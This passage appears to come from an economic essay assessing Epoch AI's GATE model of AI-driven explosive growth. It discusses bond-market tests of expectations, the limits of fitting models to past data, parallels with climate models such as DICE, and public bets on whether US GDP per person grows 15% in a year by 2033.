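Market prices offer a test that doesn't depend on past data, because they reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied it to long-term interest rates. These should be high if people expect to become far richer or expect AI to kill everyone, because either belief gives them little reason to save. Yet rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low.

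They concluded that either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or the market is badly wrong and anyone who knows better can make money by betting that interest rates will rise.

The test is strong evidence against the view that explosive growth is certain to come soon, but weak evidence against the view that it is possible. Under the preferences assumed in GATE, if everyone were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 17% a year in twenty years, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would be about 7 percentage points higher than otherwise. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the rate would be 2 points higher, and if they gave it a 10% chance, only 0.3 points higher. The effect shrinks so fast because the bond keeps its full value if the jump doesn't happen.

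Interest rates also move for other reasons. The rate on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5 percentage points above inflation when the essay appeared and about 2.7 points above it in May 2026. In the same example, a rise of that size would fit a one-in-three chance of explosive growth. It would also fit heavier government borrowing, and we can't tell from the bond market which explanation is right.

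Another objection is that the theory doesn't describe interest rates well even in ordinary times. At today's growth rate, GATE's preference parameters already imply an interest rate roughly 5 percentage points above the actual one. Precautionary saving, as in Wachter and Wachter's model, is one thing that can hold rates down.

It may also be hard to profit from the market's mistake. An investor who bets on rising rates might have to wait twenty years and could run out of money first. If the bet succeeds, the gains would come when everyone is already rich and extra money matters less, or when no one is alive to collect them. So prices may not fully reflect even the views of well-informed investors.

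### Why a good fit can mislead

Epoch AI reasonably responds to the complaint that its model doesn't fit history by arguing that a model could perfectly fit the record of economies run on human work and still be wrong about an economy where machines do the work. An economist in 1700 who fitted a model to the previous four centuries would have found almost no growth in income per person, and would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

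Robert Lucas made a similar point about economists' own models in 1976. He argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy can break down when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Full automation could surely break these relationships too, since even a new central bank rule can.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model almost entirely to the low elasticity of substitution between tasks. It argues that this elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input. Standard theory supports that argument if machines can do every task. But the argument assumes that general-purpose robots will arrive and be cheap enough, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

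Models that fit past data well have also failed to predict large breaks from past patterns. In 2007, central banks had many carefully estimated models, including some based on the Smets and Wouters model. Few of these gave banks and mortgage lending an important role, because financial trouble had done little damage to the American economy in the decades their data covered. Output then fell by about 4%, and the models gave almost no warning. Economists later added banks and credit, and the new versions fit the crisis much better.

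Past data can't test full automation, which is a reason to be very uncertain about forecasts of 30% growth and forecasts of 2% alike, but doesn't make GATE more likely to be right. The parts of GATE that past data can test, such as the return on ordinary capital or the rate at which chips wear out, should still be tested.

### The dispute over climate models

*GATE* describes itself as an integrated assessment model, a type of model economists have argued about before. The term comes from climate economics and means a model that links a physical process to the economy. In the climate versions, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages production. Nordhaus built the best-known one, DICE, and governments have used it and two similar models to estimate the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

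In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that we learn "very little" from these models. He said that modellers could get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, that the damage formula had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were no use for assessing catastrophes. He thought their worst effect was to create an illusion of precision, and he later proposed asking experts directly instead.

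In the 2016 version of DICE, damage rises with the square of the warming, so three degrees reduces output by about 2% and six degrees by about 8.5%. Economists had some evidence about small amounts of warming and almost none about six degrees, so the 8.5% figure came mostly from the choice to square the warming. GATE's straight-line relationship between computing power and automation has the same weakness, since nobody has observed that relationship beyond the first few tasks.

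Defenders such as John Weyant and the co-authors Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied in 2017 that governments have to put some value on emissions, and that with a model, people can at least see where the value comes from. Experts who give a single number are also using a model, but one that nobody else can inspect. The defenders thought the remedy was to improve the models' weak parts.

Researchers replaced the old damage formulas with separate estimates for deaths, farming, energy use and rising seas, based on far more data. In 2022 a team led by Kevin Rennert put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at $185, more than three times the $51 that the US government was using. So Pindyck was right that the earlier figures were unreliable, but better evidence could replace them, as the defenders had argued.

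GATE is at an earlier stage than DICE was. Climate economists could rely on well-tested physics for how emissions warm the planet, and they could measure how hot years affect harvests. No comparable theory links computing power to automated work. But AI systems already do some of that work, so Epoch AI will not have to wait a century for evidence. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as a next step. *GATE* also proposes a public collection of AI growth models, with regular comparisons of how well each has performed.

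### Tests with a date

Some people in this debate have agreed in advance on what would prove them wrong. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho made in August 2026 with Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person grows by 15% or more within a year at any point up to the end of 2033, and Moll's side wins otherwise. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

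Under the bet's terms, growth counts only if output rises at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession isn't enough. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. More people seem to have joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's.

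An older bet allows more time and sets a higher threshold. Matthew Barnett, who helped write *GATE*, has bet Ted Sanders that the world's output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, describes the terms, and Caplan offers to bet against Barnett as well.

Bets like these force people to state exactly what they expect and by when, which the models often leave open. But each bet gives only one yes-or-no answer. Moll would win the same amount whether American growth stayed at 2% or reached 10% a year in 2033, even though at 10% almost every mainstream ten-year forecast would have been far too low.

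A win for MacAskill would settle much more than a win for Moll. Growth of 15% would show that an advanced economy can expand that fast, which many economists doubt. Slow growth until 2033 would rule out GATE's default dates but not its main idea. For example, someone who gives explosive growth a 50% chance this century, including a 20% chance by the end of 2033, should lower the 50% only to about 38% if 2033 passes without it.
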